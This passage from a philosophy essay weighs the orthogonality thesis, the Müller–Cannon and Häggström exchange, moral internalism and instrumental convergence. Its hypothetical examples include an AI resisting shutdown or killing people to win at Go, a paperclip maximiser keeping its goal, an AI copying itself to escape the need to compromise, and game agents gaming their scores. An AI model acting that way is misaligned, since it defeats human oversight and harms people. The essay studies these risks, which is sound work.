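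Chappell replies in the post that Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so his preference may not depend on the calendar at all. Locked in a dungeon with no way to tell the date, Indy could infer from his own calm that it was Tuesday. To test whether Indy cares about the date or the feeling, Chappell proposes a choice. A machine can give Indy intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it is Wednesday, or it can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

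Chappell is right that Indy is not a pure case of indifference to Tuesdays. But an agent could choose intense suffering on Tuesday without contradicting himself, and he seems irrational to us because of what he wants. Coherence alone therefore doesn't exclude him, and a criterion that does needs a view about which things are worth wanting.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom avoided this dispute by talking about intelligence instead of rationality. His *orthogonality thesis*, discussed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants only to make paperclips. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough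 memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Parfit's man could be extremely intelligent in this sense, even if Parfit was right to call him irrational. Bostrom likewise says that even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's man to argue the other way, claiming that if he were fully rational he would realize that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad his pain is. But this argument relies on the richer notion of rationality that Bostrom set aside.

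Bostrom sets aside the question of whether a system deserves to be called rational because, he says, skill at planning matters most for predicting what the system will do. His definition would be circular in motive if he had only wanted to protect his thesis, but this is a good separate reason, and it would appeal to someone who had no opinion about which goals machines might have. If a machine is going to compete with us for steel, we need to know how well it plans, whether or not it deserves to be called rational.

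However, much of the thesis follows from the definition alone, because skill at reaching goals doesn't by itself favour any particular goal. The definition doesn't show that highly skilled minds with arbitrary goals can exist. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that they can, both as theoretical agents such as Hutter's AIXI and as physically possible machines. As *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out, people sometimes jump from this possibility to the much stronger claim that AI is likely to be hostile. Bostrom's definition can't support that claim, which depends on how people build and train these systems.

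Defining intelligence to include concern for others would make the thesis false, but a machine that planned better than any human and aimed only to make paperclips would be just as dangerous even if we didn't call it intelligent.

### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the usual argument for the danger of AI relies on two different senses of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument as follows:

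1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They think the first premise is about *general intelligence*, the full range of human abilities, only greater, and the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at reaching given goals. Human beings can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with more general intelligence than ours should be able to as well. If the first premise is true only of general intelligence and the second only of instrumental intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

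Müller and Cannon's main illustration is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all human beings would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary. A machine that can think about its power supply instead of its next move has already taken a wider view of its situation, and they see no reason why it shouldn't go on to question its goal.

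Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will stop it from concluding that the moon is. Likewise, a Go machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. The correct answer may be no if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and is yes if it means "breaks the Ten Commandments", but in the second case the machine has no reason to care.

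Reflecting on goals requires some standard for comparing them, and Häggström thinks a paperclip maximiser would use the one it has. If asked whether it should protect ecosystems instead, it would work out which goal leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep its own. In one exception he imagines, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

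The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. This is the same dodge as saying that a creature without modus ponens was never a mind, because it means that no machine that changed its goals on moral grounds could count against the orthogonality thesis. Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind.

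He also argues that moral facts would stop such a machine only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would make it act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Even if it were true, people might not be safe, because the correct morality might favour replacing them with matter that feels more pleasure. He also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that intelligent agents might settle on one of several goals, which would leave designers a limited choice.

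*Moral internalism* is the view that moral judgement is linked to motivation. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism. He argues that even a strong form of internalism would not assure us that a superintelligence would act morally. A professor of ethics might argue brilliantly about right and wrong but never feel moved to act accordingly. Internalists accept that such people are possible, but say that they aren't making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not be a counterexample to internalism. On this view, "everyone who judges that killing is wrong is moved not to kill" is true because of how internalists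 use the word "judges", so we can't use it to predict what a machine will do.

Müller and Cannon are right that a highly capable machine could think about its goals, but this doesn't show that it would have any motive to change them. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, critics would need to show that some abilities can't develop without particular goals. Peter Railton has suggested something similar, that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may be connected, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. But Dung points out that developers can train systems to maximise almost any score they specify, including trivial ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points without playing the game properly. He leaves open whether developers could also train systems that handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks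 to maximise almost any score.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. It concludes that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic. This is a good reason to expect evolved creatures to care about food and safety. The argument is less convincing for machines that people train for other purposes, and a wolf's values are not moral just because they help it survive.

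Two other recent papers concern a different step in the argument for AI risk, the claim that agents with almost any goal would find it useful to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats orthogonality as a separate premise and finds that nobody has yet formalised the claim about power in a satisfactory, general way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the claim don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument for AI risk. If these criticisms are right, that argument could fail even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

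### Whether ethics is worse off than science

Hallquist claimed that the lack of universally compelling arguments is no worse for ethics than for science. The strongest point in favour of this came from a commenter in his thread, who asked why people expect all rational agents to share one prior but let each have its own goals. *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) makes a similar comparison. It starts from an account on which a priori truths, those we can know without observation, are the beliefs everyone would reach after making their views as coherent as possible. Replacing "belief" with "desire" yields roughly Smith's account of value, and the post claims that we have as much reason to expect convergence in one case as in the other. This seems correct if coherence is the only requirement. Coherence doesn't force the mirror-image reasoner at the urn to expect another red ball or Clippy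 to value human life.

The comparison fails if we judge by success. Suppose that two paperclip maximisers and two famine charities bet on the colour of the fourth ball drawn from urns in which every number of reds is equally likely. One member of each pair follows Laplace's rule and the other follows the mirror-image rule. Each right guess earns a maximiser 1,000 paperclips or a charity £1,000. Over 100 games, those following Laplace's rule can expect to win 70,000 paperclips or £70,000, and those following the mirror-image rule 30,000 paperclips or £30,000. The mirror-image rule therefore earns less than half as much, whatever its users want to win. Wanting paperclips instead of famine relief doesn't make their guesses any less accurate.

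Whether the parity claim holds therefore depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Must the mind use induction? | Must it act on moral arguments? | Does the parity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being physically possible | No | No | Yes |
| Having beliefs, by Cherniak's standard | No | No | Yes |
| Coherence, or approval by its own standards | No | No | Yes |
| Accurate predictions in our world | Very probably | No | No |
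| Never falling far behind the best available method of prediction | Yes, about methods | No | No |
| Success at many different goals in our world | Very probably | No, though cooperation often helps | No |
| True beliefs about everything, including morality | Very probably | Only if moral facts motivate | Depends on what moral claims are |

The "very probably" entries themselves rely on induction, but they still show a difference between the two subjects to anyone who trusts induction, and almost everyone on both sides of the dispute does.

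One participant in the thread tried to restore the parity by arguing that any agents who live together, can hurt one another and have to share limited resources will need a morality. Another replied that this works only while nobody is powerful enough to ignore the rest, and that an AI could copy itself or buy enough computers to avoid having to compromise. The reply is persuasive. Even among equals, Clippy might keep its promises only as long as doing so got it more paperclips.

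None of this rules out moral truths. As another commenter noted, mathematical arguments don't persuade intelligent people who have no interest in mathematics, and nobody concludes that mathematics is a matter of taste. Hallquist was right to that extent. But agreement among independent, capable minds is evidence for a scientific theory, and we can't have the same kind of evidence for moral claims if equally capable minds need not care about morality. People could look for such agreement among human beings, provided they don't choose their judges as Elga's Ann would, by counting Beth as unreliable because she disagrees with Ann about most moral questions.
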